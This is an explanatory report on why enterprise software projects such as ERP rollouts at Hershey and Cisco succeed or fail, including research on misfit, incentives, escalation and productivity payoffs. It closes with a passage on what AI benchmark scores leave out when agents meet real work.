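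Hershey's third-quarter profit fell 19% from a year earlier. Shareholders bore the loss, along with retailers who had gaps on their shelves. Because Hershey is a private-sector company, no public auditor investigated, and the evidence comes mainly from its statements to investors and from the trade press. That evidence is therefore weaker than for Birmingham or Phoenix, especially about who made which decision.

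Hershey kept SAP's R/3 software and upgraded to a newer version in 2002, finishing ahead of schedule and under budget. This suggests that the software could run Hershey's business.

### Cisco

In January 1994, a workaround that Cisco staff used to access the company's main database went wrong and corrupted the data, and the company largely shut down for two days. Austin, Nolan and Cotteleer (1998) describe what followed in *Cisco Systems, Inc.: Implementing ERP*, a Harvard Business School case study. Managers chose Oracle's ERP package, and the board approved a $15 million budget and a nine-month schedule.

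Cisco's managers aimed to go live at the end of January 1995 to avoid disrupting the busy last quarter of the financial year. Hershey had also planned to avoid its busy season, but it went ahead even after a delay pushed go-live into that season.

Cisco staffed the project with some of its best people from every department that would use the system. In a series of conference-room trials, they ran orders and other everyday work through the software. The first trials showed where Oracle's standard processes did not fit. Cisco had hoped to avoid customising, but it had to assign about 30 developers to make changes for three months. So customising in itself does not explain why Birmingham failed. Cisco identified the changes it needed early and tested them before go-live.

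The launch still went badly. In the first weeks, the system crashed nearly once a day on average, and the share of orders that Cisco shipped on time fell from 95% to about 75%. The hardware was too small for the load, and the software handled the number of transactions poorly. Cisco had missed this because its tests used only part of the database and didn't run all the processes together. But its hardware contract specified a level of performance instead of a list of machines, so the supplier had to pay for the extra equipment. Senior managers gave the problem their full attention, and the system became stable within about three months.

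Someone judging Cisco's project in February 1995 might well have called it a failure. But Cisco's problems were easier to fix than Birmingham's, because a company can buy more computing power much faster than it can correct a year of wrongly recorded transactions. Cisco was also a young company with far fewer old rules and agreements than a government, so its nine-month timeline is not a fair target for a large public body.

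### What failed first

These cases are a selected sample, so they cannot show how often projects fail or how often each cause is to blame. They are well known because the damage was large or, in Cisco's case, because the company was willing to tell a business school how it succeeded. Ordinary projects that run 10% over budget do not get detailed reports. Public bodies are also more likely to appear because they have to publish findings that private firms can keep private.

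The choice of cases also makes it hard to tell causes from common conditions. Optimistic reports and overstretched managers may be nearly as common in projects that succeed, but auditors rarely look for them there. Auditors are also experts in management and controls, so they are likely to trace a failure to a management decision.

Given those limits, the table shows a judgement of what went wrong first in each case. "Later" marks other important failings, and a dash means the accounts above give no strong reason to treat that part as a main cause. Governance here means who makes the decisions, what they know and who can stop the project.

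| Case | Software or hardware | Data | Configuration | Process | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | – | Later: poor records loaded into the system | Later: customised bank reconciliation failed | Later: staff unprepared for new ways of working | **First:** weak oversight from the start let officers depart from the approved plan |
| Phoenix | – | – | Later: missing pay functions | Later: experienced pay advisers gone before go-live | **First:** officials cut the system to fit the budget |
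| Hershey | – | Later: stock locations missing | – | Later: informal storage no longer worked | **First:** managers compressed the schedule and went live in the busy season |
| Cisco | **First:** too little capacity for the load | – | – | – | Later: incomplete tests before go-live, then a quick recovery |

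## Why does software that works in one organisation fail in another?

When two organisations run the same package and only one gets into trouble, a fault in the package cannot be the whole explanation, because both have it. Since about 1980, researchers have looked for other causes inside the organisations, mostly by interviewing people who work there. They have studied how well a package fits the work, who loses by using it, what staff know but have never written down, and why managers keep paying for troubled projects.

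### Misfit

Companies used to decide how they wanted to work and then write or buy software to match. Drawing on his study of more than 50 businesses, Davenport (1998) argues in *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System* that ERP reversed this order. Companies buy the package first and then often have to change how they work to fit it.

A vendor designs a package around assumptions about how companies in general operate, and the buyer can adjust it only within the options the vendor provides. SAP's R/3 had more than 3,000 configuration tables, and the computer maker Dell spent over a year going through them. Even so, the options may not cover an unusual practice. Davenport describes a company that sometimes sent its most important customers goods it had already allocated to someone else, which its new system did not allow.

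Software can harm a company it doesn't fit. Davenport imagines a manufacturer whose customers pay extra because it delivers spare parts 25% faster than its competitors, often by going around its own formal procedures. After the company installs an ERP system, every order has to follow the same fixed procedure. The company's data improve, but its parts now arrive no sooner than anyone else's, so customers have no reason to pay more. The company is worse off even though the software works as designed. A competitor that sells on price has no speed advantage to lose, so it could gain from the same package.

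In the 1990s, seven large public hospitals in Singapore each chose the same ERP package. One of them invited researchers to review its rollout. *Enterprise Resource Planning* (Soh, Kien and Tay-Yap, 2000) uses the hospital's project documents and interviews with its project team to list the misfits between the software and the hospital's needs, and to trace how the hospital dealt with each. Some misfits concerned data, such as a field for first names that held only 30 characters. Others concerned functions, such as a billing module that could handle complicated insurance claims but not a patient paying in instalments at the counter, which is common in Singapore because patients pay much of the cost themselves.

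The most common misfits were in the reports that the system could produce. Patients in Singapore's public hospitals choose a "bed class", from a single room to a ward with six or more beds, and the government pays a larger subsidy for the more crowded rooms. The package did not distinguish bed classes, so it could record a four-night stay but could not produce the report by bed class that the hospital needed to claim its subsidy. Hospitals paid the vendor to extract the raw data, and staff then compiled the missing reports themselves.

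Soh and colleagues found fewer misfits in accounting, where international standards make hospitals alike, than in patient care. They also found benefits, because the system gave managers information about costs that they had never had. The misfits made the work more awkward and the rollout more expensive, but did not cause the rollout to fail.

Strong and Volkoff, who studied the misfits in another rollout for three years, distinguished deficiencies from impositions. A deficiency is something the organisation needs and the package lacks, such as bed class. An imposition is a way of working that the package forces on staff, such as the much longer list of codes that the hospital's staff had to enter. A vendor can fix a deficiency by adding a feature, but impositions are harder to remove because the shared database often depends on them. Jegorova and Grabis (2025) warn in their research review,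 *Resolving System-Organizational Misfits*, that this classification may be partly out of date, since ERP packages have changed a great deal.

An organisation can find many misfits early if it looks for them. Elf Atochem, a chemicals company that Davenport counts as a success, installed R/3 in one business unit at a time. The first unit shipped everything in packages, but the second shipped mostly in bulk, which the system did not handle properly. The project team changed the configuration and used the new version from then on. If all twelve units had gone live together, the company would have discovered the same misfit while trying to fill every unit's orders.

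### Incentives and power

Even a system that fits the work can fail if the people who enter the data lose by doing so. *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980) reconstructs the history of an accounting system at a large chemical and energy company from interviews, internal memos and meeting minutes. Before the system, accountants in each division kept their own records and sent summaries to head office, so they could explain anything unusual before their superiors saw it. The new system put every transaction into one database under head office's control, so head office's accountants could look into a division's affairs whenever they liked.

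They were delighted with the system, but many of the divisional accountants hated it. Although it doubled the work of recording data, one division kept its old ledgers by hand for two years, until someone took them away. Whenever the two sets of books disagreed, the division insisted that its own were right.

The system also broke down often, and its reports were late. The company had fixed most of these technical faults by March 1978. A year later, the divisional accountants used the system for balance sheets and taxes but still resisted using it to analyse profits, which suggests that the faults had not caused the resistance. Markus concludes that the accountants were defending their control over information. This is plausible, but they also had a practical objection. To get profit reports from the new system, they would have had to enter every transaction under one of a thousand product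 codes, and they already had another system that produced the reports with no extra work.

*Implementation Politics* (Markus, 1981) gives better evidence by comparing two factories in the same company. The Athens plant cast metal aircraft parts, and the Capital City plant machined them. Athens had to scrap about 40% of its castings and rarely delivered on time. When the company introduced a production planning system at both plants, Capital City adopted it quickly and Athens resisted it for years. Both plants had the same senior manager, who strongly supported the system, and both had the chance to help design it. The system's inventory component was even based on a program that Athens already used.

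The plants differed in what they stood to gain. The system would let Capital City see how far behind Athens was, which was useful to Capital City and embarrassing to Athens. Athens kept running its old program and updated the new one only to satisfy headquarters, which then found errors in its forecasts. Headquarters supplied the extra reports Athens said it needed, but most of Athens's planners still did not use the system. They began to do so in 1979, when it became useful to them because orders had increased and they could no longer keep the schedule in their heads.

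Sometimes using a system isn't worth an employee's time, even though nobody opposes it. Orlikowski (1992), in *Learning from Notes*, studied an office of a large consultancy that had bought Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions, so that its consultants could pool their expertise. The study drew on 91 interviews and began before the software arrived, so it did not depend only on people's memories.

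The consultants took up email enthusiastically but shared hardly any expertise. The firm judged them on the hours they billed to clients, and they could not bill for time spent writing up what they knew. They were also competing for few promotions, and those who failed to rise were expected to leave. One consultant, who was trying to become known for a specialism, said of sharing it, "you'd get the credit not me". It made sense for someone in this position to read what others contributed and contribute nothing, but if everyone did that, there would be nothing to read.

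The firm's own technical staff did not have to bill hours or compete for promotion as the consultants did, and they used Notes to share expertise. This comparison holds the firm and the software constant, but it does not isolate the effect of incentives, because the technical staff would also have understood the program better. The consultants had received little training, and before the installation one had wondered whether Notes was a new version of a spreadsheet.

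The same product did well at a software company. *Evolving with Notes* (Orlikowski, 1995) found that customer support staff there had used it to build a searchable record of past problems, which grew from about 4,000 entries to 35,000 in two years. Staff estimated that they could solve between 35% and 75% of calls just by searching this record. Managers had made the quality of entries part of each employee's appraisal, so time spent writing them counted as work. The company had also run two pilots and already had a cooperative culture, and any of these differences from the consultancy could have contributed to the better result.

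### Unwritten rules and workarounds

Soh and colleagues suspected that the hardest knowledge to transfer during a rollout is how the organisation actually works, because much of it is not written down. The vendor doesn't know enough about the staff's work, and the staff don't know enough about the package, to notice every conflict between the two. The hospital's staff had studied the vendor's descriptions of its standard processes but found them too general. One executive said, "We needed to go down two or three levels."

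The imaginary pump manufacturer illustrates what happens when a rule stays hidden. It buys castings from two foundries, North at $40 each and South at $46, and its policy is to buy from the cheapest approved supplier. The purchasing manager explains this policy to the ERP team, which sets the system to order 500 castings from the cheapest supplier whenever stock falls below 200. In tests, every order is correct.

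However, the buyers know that North's castings leak in high-pressure pumps, so they have always ordered castings for those pumps from South, under the same part number. The manager has not placed an order for years and has forgotten this. The buyers don't mention the practice to the team, partly because it seems obvious and partly because it breaks the policy.

A month after the system goes live, the stock of castings falls below 200 just before a large run of high-pressure pumps, and the system orders 500 more from North. A buyer notices and cancels the order. That night the system checks the stock, which is still low, and places the order again. She gives up and phones South, as she used to.

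South's castings arrive in time and the factory makes the pumps. But the castings came without a purchase order, so South's invoice for $23,000 matches nothing in the system and the accounts department won't pay it. The company has also spent $20,000 on castings from North that it did not need yet. After sixty days without payment, South stops delivering, and the factory has to stop making high-pressure pumps.

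The software did exactly what the team had specified, so testing it against the specification could not have exposed the problem. Giving the high-pressure castings their own part number would fix it and takes only a few minutes. Learning that they need one is the hard part, although an AI model that could read the buyers' old emails might work that out.

The buyer's phone call was a workaround that saved that month's production but caused the later stoppage. Of the studies that Jegorova and Grabis reviewed, one treats workarounds as a way for staff to learn and adapt, and another shows how they can make a misfit worse. A manager who bans workarounds without asking why staff use them loses a good source of information about what the system lacks.

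*Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, by Heeks, offers a more general theory, that projects fail when the situation the designers had in mind differs too much from the one users are in. Heeks calls this difference the design-reality gap. He considers it especially large when an organisation imports a system designed for another country, when a government buys one designed for private companies, or when designers assume that people follow formal procedures but office politics and habit matter more. His remedy is for local staff to improvise, changing the design or the way they work until the system fits the work closely enough.

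Heeks estimated in 2003 that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries failed totally, 50% failed partially and 15% succeeded, according to *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014). A total failure meant that the government never used the system or abandoned it immediately. These rough estimates do not show that the gap caused the failures.

The theory's generality is also a weakness. After a failure, people can nearly always find some difference between the design and reality, so the theory explains little unless someone measures the gap beforehand. Masiero's *The Origins of Failure* describes a different problem, in which a system seems to match what its users want but still disappoints other people with an important stake in it. For example, a payroll system could suit the payroll clerks perfectly but not give the finance director the savings that justified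 buying it.

### Bad news and continued spending

An organisation could correct many of these problems if the people in charge heard about them in time, but reporting a problem can harm the person who reports it. An employee at the Capital City plant told Markus that a former plant manager had given his boss bad news and had it used against him. After that, the manager gave headquarters as little cost information as he could, and he held back new computer systems because he feared headquarters would demand to see any report they produced. This is one colleague's recollection, but it fits what auditors found in Birmingham and in the Canadian payroll project, where senior people learned of serious problems too late.

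Managers who do know about the problems may still keep putting money into a failing project, which researchers call escalation of commitment. *Pulling the plug* (Keil, 1995) describes IT projects that keep using up resources without ever reaching their goal.

Suppose a company has spent $9 million on a system. Finishing it will cost another $4 million, and the finished system will be worth $3 million. The company should stop, because it cannot get the $9 million back and would be paying $4 million for something worth $3 million. But if the project manager reports that only $1 million of work is left, finishing appears to be worth the money. When that million is gone, the manager can ask for another. Once the company has spent both, only $2 million of work remains, and finishing is now the right decision, even though the company should have stopped when $4 million of work remained.

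*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) estimated that 30% to 40% of IT projects escalate to some degree. People rated these projects significantly worse than others, both on rollout and on keeping to budget and schedule.

Keil and colleagues then tested four theories of why projects escalate. Managers may want to prove their original decision right, take bigger risks to recover money already lost, or have private information and interests that differ from their employer's. The fourth theory, which did best, is that people become keener to finish as the end seems closer, known as the completion effect. A statistical model using this effect correctly classified over 70% of the projects that escalated and over 70% of those that did not.

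Guessing at random would get about half of each group right, so the completion effect does help tell them apart, though the model could still be wrong about more than a quarter of projects. It is also unclear which causes which. A project that has dragged on for years has probably been "nearly finished" for much of that time, so escalation may partly explain why it seems close to the end.

Escalation helps explain why a mismatch that would have been cheap to fix in the first month can end up costing millions, but it cannot explain why a package suits one organisation and not another.

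### How good is the evidence?

Much of the other research on IT failure consists of lists of success factors, which researchers compile by asking people what helped or harmed their projects. Markus noted in 1980 that one study had already named over 100 factors, and a more recent review of e-government failures by Kissaka identifies 18 causal factors and 181 root causes. Almost every project, including the successful ones, must have had some of these problems, so the list doesn't tell a manager which ones matter.

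Hindsight also affects the answers. People may remember the same behaviour by managers as support after a success and as neglect after a failure. Markus's two factories show how misleading such answers can be. Most lists of success factors include support from top management, but both plants had it. Capital City took part in the design and accepted the system, while Athens held back and resisted. Markus argues that Athens did both because it had nothing to gain. If so, involving Athens more in the design would not have helped, but a survey would have counted the two plants as evidence that involving users leads to success.

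Research on misfit also has weaknesses. Jegorova and Grabis started with 170 papers and found 11 relevant enough to analyse. Several of these studied a single organisation, definitions of misfit varied, and the reviewers found no good comparisons of which remedies work best. Few studies match failed projects with similar successful ones, which is also a weakness of the audits of famous failures.

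Blaming "organisational" causes can also excuse poor software. Davenport writes that enterprise systems fail mainly because of business problems rather than technical ones, and that companies will often do better to change their processes than to customise the package. This view benefits vendors, but some misfits are limitations of the product, such as a 30-character limit on first names. A user in Singapore was understandably surprised that "something so sophisticated can't handle a simple modification like that". *ERP misfit-reduction strategies* (2013) found that changing the software significantly reduced the harm from process misfits, while changing the organisation helped mainly with superficial misfits, such as how data appeared on the screen. If that is right, telling staff to adapt is often the wrong advice for the most important misfits.

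Of these causes, incentives have the best support. Markus and Orlikowski each compared groups with the same software and employer but different reasons to use the software, and the groups acted in line with their interests. Markus also checked whether resistance ended when the company fixed the technical faults. The samples are tiny, and Markus calls the evidence from the two systems little more than suggestive, but this evidence is better than a list of factors because these tests could have shown the theory to be wrong.

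Misfit remains a credible cause of extra cost and delay, because anyone can check whether a package has, say, a field for bed class without knowing how the project turned out. But the Singapore hospital had many misfits and still benefited, so counting them is probably a poor way to predict failure. Escalation also remains a credible explanation of how losses grow, because Keil and colleagues compared projects that escalated with projects that did not. The case for unwritten rules relies more on plausibility, since researchers cannot easily count rules that nobody has written down. The design-reality gap is more useful for choosing questions to ask before a rollout than for explaining the outcome afterwards.

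The evidence therefore supports the claim that software can work properly and still bring an organisation little benefit. It does not show how often this happens, or what share of failed projects had good software.

*eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, a briefing by the Development Informatics Group at the University of Manchester, asks why government projects still fail when people have long known the reasons. The research on incentives suggests one answer. Even if the managers at the consultancy had read and accepted Orlikowski's findings, their consultants would have had no reason to share what they knew until the firm changed how it decided promotions.

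## Do enterprise systems pay off in the end, and how long does it take?

By 2002, more than three-quarters of the global Fortune 1000 had installed SAP's ERP package, according to Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006) in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* Such wide adoption suggests that ERP has some value, but it is weak evidence because the benefits are hard to calculate in advance and companies copy each other. Ugrin, Morris and Ott (2016), in *A Study of How Underperforming Firms Follow Industry Leaders When Adopting ERP*, cite earlier research in which managers were more likely to say they would adopt ERP if they thought successful competitors had done so.

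Researchers who measured companies before and after their systems went live provide better evidence. They found clear improvements in everyday operations, such as faster deliveries, but the gains in profit were much less certain.

### Deliveries before and after go-live

In 2002, McAfee published a study of a natural experiment at an American high-tech manufacturer. The company switched every department that handled customer orders to a new enterprise system at the same moment and made no other big process changes at the time. This made it easier to separate the effect of the software from that of a reorganisation.

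Customers immediately began waiting longer for their orders, and fewer orders arrived on time. Performance then improved gradually as staff learned the system, and after several months it was significantly better than before the switch. McAfee checked whether changes in order volumes, production, stock, staff numbers or new products could explain this pattern, but none did so well. The study covers only one company, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

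Cotteleer and Bendoly (2006), in *Order Lead-Time Improvement Following Enterprise Information Technology Implementation*, found a different pattern at a company they call Tristen. Lead time, the number of days between receiving an order and filling it, had been stable, but it fell as soon as the new system went live and kept falling afterwards. They link the continuing decline to Tristen's existing efforts to improve its processes, which became more effective with the new system.

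An earlier paper by Cotteleer gives more detail about Tristen, a $4 billion maker of computer components. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do ES Packages Drive Convergence?* reports that Cotteleer used data on about 113,000 orders, from a year before go-live to two years after. In North America, lead time fell from 50.6 days four months before go-live to 29.5 days one month after. Europe and Asia were already faster and gained less. All three regions then slipped for most of the first year, so an evaluation after ten months would have found the gain fading. A long improvement followed and lasted until the data ended.

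The three regions performed more alike just after go-live but later diverged again, even though they had the same software and owner. Cotteleer suggests that they differed in who worked on the rollout and how much support they received afterwards.

A dip in performance seems to be common but not inevitable. O'Leary (2000), in *After Going Live*, writes that organisations typically need three to nine months to stabilise a new ERP system, and cites a Deloitte survey in which one in four firms reported some drop in performance after go-live. Cisco took about three months to recover from its crashes and late shipments, which is at the quick end of O'Leary's range.

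### Productivity and profit

The gains from faster deliveries may not cover the cost of the system. To look for wider effects, Hitt and colleagues matched US licence records for SAP's R/3 from 1986 to 1998 with the accounts of listed US companies, about 350 of which had adopted R/3. Compared with other listed companies in the same industry and year, adopters were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive, depending on the measure of output. Investors also valued them about 13% more highly, relative to their assets.

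These advantages shrank when Hitt and colleagues looked only at large companies and allowed for how much computer equipment each owned. The productivity advantage was then 1.7% to 2.7%, and the market value advantage fell from 13% to less than 3%. Much of the original 13% may therefore reflect the kind of company that buys ERP rather than the effect of ERP itself.

Hitt and colleagues also compared adopters with their own past performance. Productivity rose by 3.6% during installation and fell by 4.7% once installation was complete, which left it about 1% below the starting level. By another measure of output, it rose by 2.4% and then fell by 1.7%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the fall at completion was larger and significant among the companies for which they had data on computers.

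This timing is hard to reconcile with earlier research, in which installation took an average of 21 months and benefits began after an average of 31. Hitt and colleagues suggest that companies were already using parts of the system before they declared the project finished. Some early gains may also have come from simple savings that companies made during the project, such as holding less stock. Maintenance costs could later have offset part of these gains.

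The data include few observations after installation was complete, so Hitt and colleagues could not see whether productivity recovered. Investors apparently expected it to, though they could have been wrong. By the end of installation, adopters' market value was 7.9% higher than before they started, after allowing for their assets and general changes in the market.

Aral and colleagues used later records, covering 623 listed US companies from 1998 to 2005. After the systems went live, sales per employee were about 7% higher, companies turned over their stock about 15% faster, and sales per dollar of assets were about 17% higher. But there was no significant gain in profit margins, return on assets or overall productivity, which takes account of capital and materials as well as labour. Sales per employee can be misleading, because it rises when a company pays an outside firm to do its packing,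 even if the packing costs as much as before.

They also looked for benefits one, two or three years after go-live and found none that were statistically significant. This weakens the assumption that a late payoff is normal, but it does not rule one out. The estimated gain in return on assets in the third year was about 11%, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Studies of share prices have had mixed results. Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) examined 186 announcements of ERP projects and found some evidence of better profitability but none of better returns for shareholders. Morris's *Measuring The Impact Of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems On Shareholder Value* reports that 145 adopters had unusually high returns for the first five years after installation. Share prices are also an awkward test, because if investors correctly predict the benefits when a company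 announces its project, the price rises then and should not rise again when the benefits arrive.

### Complementary investment

Licences account for only 16% of a typical ERP project's cost, according to Hitt and colleagues, who attribute 60% to setup, 14% to hardware, and 10% to training and other internal staff costs. This breakdown probably leaves out some costs, such as the hours managers spend deciding who should approve a discount.

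Economists call spending on new processes, skills and data "complementary investment" because it makes the technology more valuable. Suppose the imaginary pump manufacturer installs a system that can calculate delivery dates but still makes its salespeople telephone the factory to confirm each one. It is then paying for both the new system and the old process. To benefit from the system, it has to correct the production data, retrain the salespeople and give the factory planner other work.

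Research on computers in general supports this idea. Hitt and colleagues summarise a survey by Brynjolfsson and Hitt in which companies that invested more in redesigning their processes were more productive. Related work found that computers were worth more to companies with skilled workers and with teams that made their own decisions.

In the SAP records, companies that installed only the core modules, chiefly manufacturing and finance, were no more productive than companies without R/3. Those that added the human resources module were 8% to 9% more productive than non-adopters. Hitt and colleagues think this may be because companies that bought the module were also investing in better ways of managing their staff. If so, the gain came partly from those investments, and a company that bought the module without making them should not expect the same gain.

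Most of this evidence is correlational, and a well-run company may be good at both redesigning work and making money without one causing the other. McAfee's manufacturer is also a partial counterexample, since it benefited without changing its processes much at the time, though it still had to spend months learning, which was also an investment.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that you could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies had been buying computers for about two decades, yet productivity growth had slowed. This became known as the productivity paradox.

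Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain the delay partly as a measurement problem. They argue that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, require large complementary investments before they pay off. Factories, for example, took a generation to change their layouts to make full use of electric power. Much of this investment goes into intangibles such as skills and better procedures, which official statistics mostly miss.

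Their model includes the missing investment in a standard equation for output:

Y + φI = A × F(K, L, U)

Y is the output that statisticians measure. I is the intangible investment made during the year, and φ is its price, so φI is its value. On the right, K is measured capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and U is the stock of intangibles companies have already built up. F describes how much these inputs can produce together, and A is productivity.

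Official statistics leave out both the intangibles companies are building (φI) and the intangibles they already have (U). When companies start to adopt a new technology, they put a lot of work into intangibles but have few to use, so φI is large and U is small. The statistics miss part of what their workers produce, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, U is large and helps produce ordinary goods. Statisticians credit all the extra output from the same workers and machines to productivity, so measured growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

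Suppose a company normally produces 100 units a year. For two years, its staff spend 5% of their time redesigning their work around a new system, and then they return to their normal jobs.

| Year | Measured output | Value of redesign work | Total output | Cumulative change in measured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 | −5 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 100 | −10 |
| 3 | 108 | 0 | 108 | −2 |
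| 4 | 108 | 0 | 108 | +6 |

Productivity does not really fall in the first year. The official measure shows a 5% drop because it leaves out the valuable redesign work the staff are doing. The official figure for the third year, a jump of almost 14%, is also too large. If the company needs a return of 10% a year on its investments, 1 of the 8 extra units is the normal return on the 10 units of redesign work, and only the other 7 are a true gain in productivity.

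The company recovers its lost output during the fourth year. If it also paid the equivalent of 10 units for the software, it would not break even until the fifth.

The dip in this example differs from the one at McAfee's manufacturer, where customers whose orders arrived late suffered a real loss that counting intangibles properly would not remove. A company can have both kinds of dip at once, and its managers may be tempted to describe all of the trouble as investment.

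Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the missing intangibles for the whole economy. If companies with an extra $1 of research and development on their books are worth an extra $2 to investors, the researchers count the second dollar as the value of intangibles that accompany the research. In the published version of the paper, they estimated that US productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017, once the intangibles that go with computer hardware and software are included (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021).

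The 15.9% figure estimates how far the official productivity level was too low. It does not mean that computers raised productivity by 15.9%, or that companies had 15.9% more money than they thought. The working paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so it widened by an average of about 0.35 percentage points a year through the end of 2017. If the estimates are right, American companies were still building up software-related intangibles faster than the benefits appeared in official figures, thirty years after Solow's remark.

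The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. If they are too optimistic about companies that own a lot of software, the method counts that optimism as intangible capital. It could also count the value of a monopoly as intangible capital, if companies with more software face less competition. These possibilities don't make the J-curve wrong, but they make the 15.9% estimate much less certain than its precision suggests.

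### Which companies are in the data

Companies with ERP systems might perform better only because successful companies buy more software. Aral and colleagues tested this by separating the date a company bought its ERP system from the date the system went live. If success led companies to buy ERP, performance should already have been higher around the time of purchase. They found no link between purchase and performance, but several measures of performance were higher after the system went live. They conclude that using ERP improved performance.

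Ugrin and colleagues found that early adopters had been beating the stock market before they adopted ERP, while late adopters had been lagging. This may not contradict Aral and colleagues, whose data begin in 1998, when many of the leading companies already had ERP. But it weakens the comparison by Hitt and colleagues, which includes those early adopters.

The late adopters improved more after adoption than the early ones did. Ugrin and colleagues suggest that the late adopters had learned from the pioneers' mistakes. Another possibility is that companies tend to improve after a few bad years, with or without new software.

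Failed projects also tend to disappear from the results. Some companies in the later data bought ERP but never went live, so the estimates of the effect of going live leave them out. FoxMeyer, a drug distributor with $7 billion in sales, went bankrupt and partly blamed its SAP project, and a bankrupt company stops publishing accounts. Suppose 80 of 100 buyers finish and gain $5 million each, while the other 20 give up and lose $10 million each. A study of the finishers would report an average gain of $5 million, but the average for all buyers is $2 million.

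Even among companies that did go live, results varied widely. Aral and colleagues found that companies that installed only ERP were about 5% less productive than the comparison group. Those that added software for managing suppliers were about 8% more productive, and those that also added customer management software were about 11% more productive. They think the most likely reason is that companies that succeed with ERP go on to buy more software. If so, the later purchases are a sign that ERP had already worked for those companies.

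Both studies also have a possible conflict of interest. SAP supplied the data for the study by Hitt and colleagues, and one of its authors, D.J. Wu, was a university liaison to SAP and had won three awards from its university programme. Wu also worked on the later study, which used a vendor's sales records. The earlier study reports a drop in productivity when installation ended, and the later one reports no clear gain in profit. A vendor would not want to advertise either result, so there is little sign that these ties affected the findings.

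### How long to wait

Supporters of a system that is doing badly can use the J-curve as an excuse, saying that the company is still investing and repeating this a year later. To be testable, their claim needs a date and a measure, such as "within a year of go-live, customers will wait less time for their orders than they did under the old system".

The measured length of an ERP project depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Scientific-Atlanta, a broadband equipment maker whose history Aral and colleagues describe, decided to buy an ERP system in 1992 but did not do so until December 1994. It began installation in July 1995, went live with the first part in April 1996 and had the full system running in January 1997. The project therefore took 18 months from the start of installation, 25 months from the purchase, or more than four years from the decision.

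The evidence suggests that everyday operations should recover within about a year of a new system going live. O'Leary's upper limit for stabilising a system is nine months, the manufacturer McAfee studied was ahead of its old performance after several months, and Tristen's temporary decline ended within about a year. In January 2023, nine months after Birmingham's Oracle system went live, a council officer could still have called its problems a normal dip. By that autumn, when the council still lacked proper audit trails, that explanation was no longer believable.

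The deadline for making a profit needs to be longer, and the evidence for choosing it is poor. The average of 31 months to the first benefits is a reasonable starting point, but it includes the installation period and doesn't show when the benefits exceed the costs.

Setting a deadline for a whole economy is even harder. If a technology may take a generation to raise output, as factory electrification did, ten disappointing years cannot prove that it won't. In the meantime, a better test is whether companies are making the complementary investments. If their staff are not redesigning work, learning new skills or correcting data, there is no hidden asset to explain the low output and no reason to expect it to rise later.

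## What does a benchmark score leave out, and can better tests include it?

Companies choosing an ERP package in the 1990s could watch demonstrations and phone other customers, but they had no public scores to compare. AI models now have dozens of public scores, but benchmark designers usually do much of the preparation that an organisation would have to do itself.

### What regular use requires

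Suppose the imaginary pump manufacturer wants an AI agent (a model that can act in other software) to handle late deliveries from suppliers.

| Requirement | In a typical benchmark | At the pump manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the task | The designers state it | The agent has to notice that castings are late before the factory runs out |
| Context | The designers attach everything the model needs | Only the buyers know that one foundry's castings leak in high-pressure pumps |
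| Access to old systems | The tools work and the model may use them | The stock records are in an old program that other software cannot reach |
| Consistency | The model gets one attempt, or a few | The agent handles fifty late deliveries a week |
| Checking | The designers pay for it | A buyer reads every order before it goes out |
| Errors | A wrong answer loses a point | A wrong order can stop the factory |

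The last row matters because most benchmarks give every task the same weight. An agent that words ten emails out of a hundred badly would get the same 90% score as one that orders the wrong castings ten times in a hundred tasks, although only the second is dangerous to the firm.

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) cites a review of 84 evaluations of AI agents, which found that researchers measured capability extensively but rarely measured how agents fitted into people's work or performed over time.

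### Small errors over many steps

Consistency is the easiest of these requirements to put into numbers. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. At 98% accuracy per step, an agent would complete a 20-step task correctly about 67% of the time (0.98^20), so it would get about one task in three wrong. Raising accuracy to 99% per step would increase the success rate to 82%, and reaching 95% would require about 99.7% per step.

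Errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose 100 orders have 20 steps each, and each step goes wrong in two of the orders. If all the errors fall in the same two difficult orders, the other 98 succeed. If no two errors fall in the same order, 40 orders go wrong and only 60 succeed. This could happen if each step has its own weakness, such as foreign currencies for the pricing step and split deliveries for the shipping step. The true success rate can be anywhere from 60% to 98%, and the usual calculation gives an answer near the bottom of that range.

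There is some evidence that errors cluster in particular tasks. Ali and colleagues report that on τ-bench, a test of customer service tasks, agents that succeeded 60% of the time on one attempt succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task only 25% of the time. If errors were independent, the second figure would be 0.6^8, or 1.7%. Agents that always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved the others a bit less than half the time would get about the same results. If an employer knew in advance which tasks were in that quarter, it could safely hand them over.

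The 98% may also be wrong. Benchmark designers usually measure it on clean inputs. With the firm's own records it might be 96%, which would cut the total to 44%. But an agent may notice its mistakes. If it corrects half of them before they do harm, the 98% becomes 99% and the total rises to 82%.

Clustered errors can also do more harm than scattered ones. A clerk may occasionally mistype a date, but an agent that misreads the German date format will get every German supplier's delivery date wrong until somebody notices.

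### Two disappointments in hospitals

In two well-studied cases, AI did well in tests but disappointed when used in hospitals. Both involved narrow models that predate today's general ones.

Epic, which makes software for patient records, sold American hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

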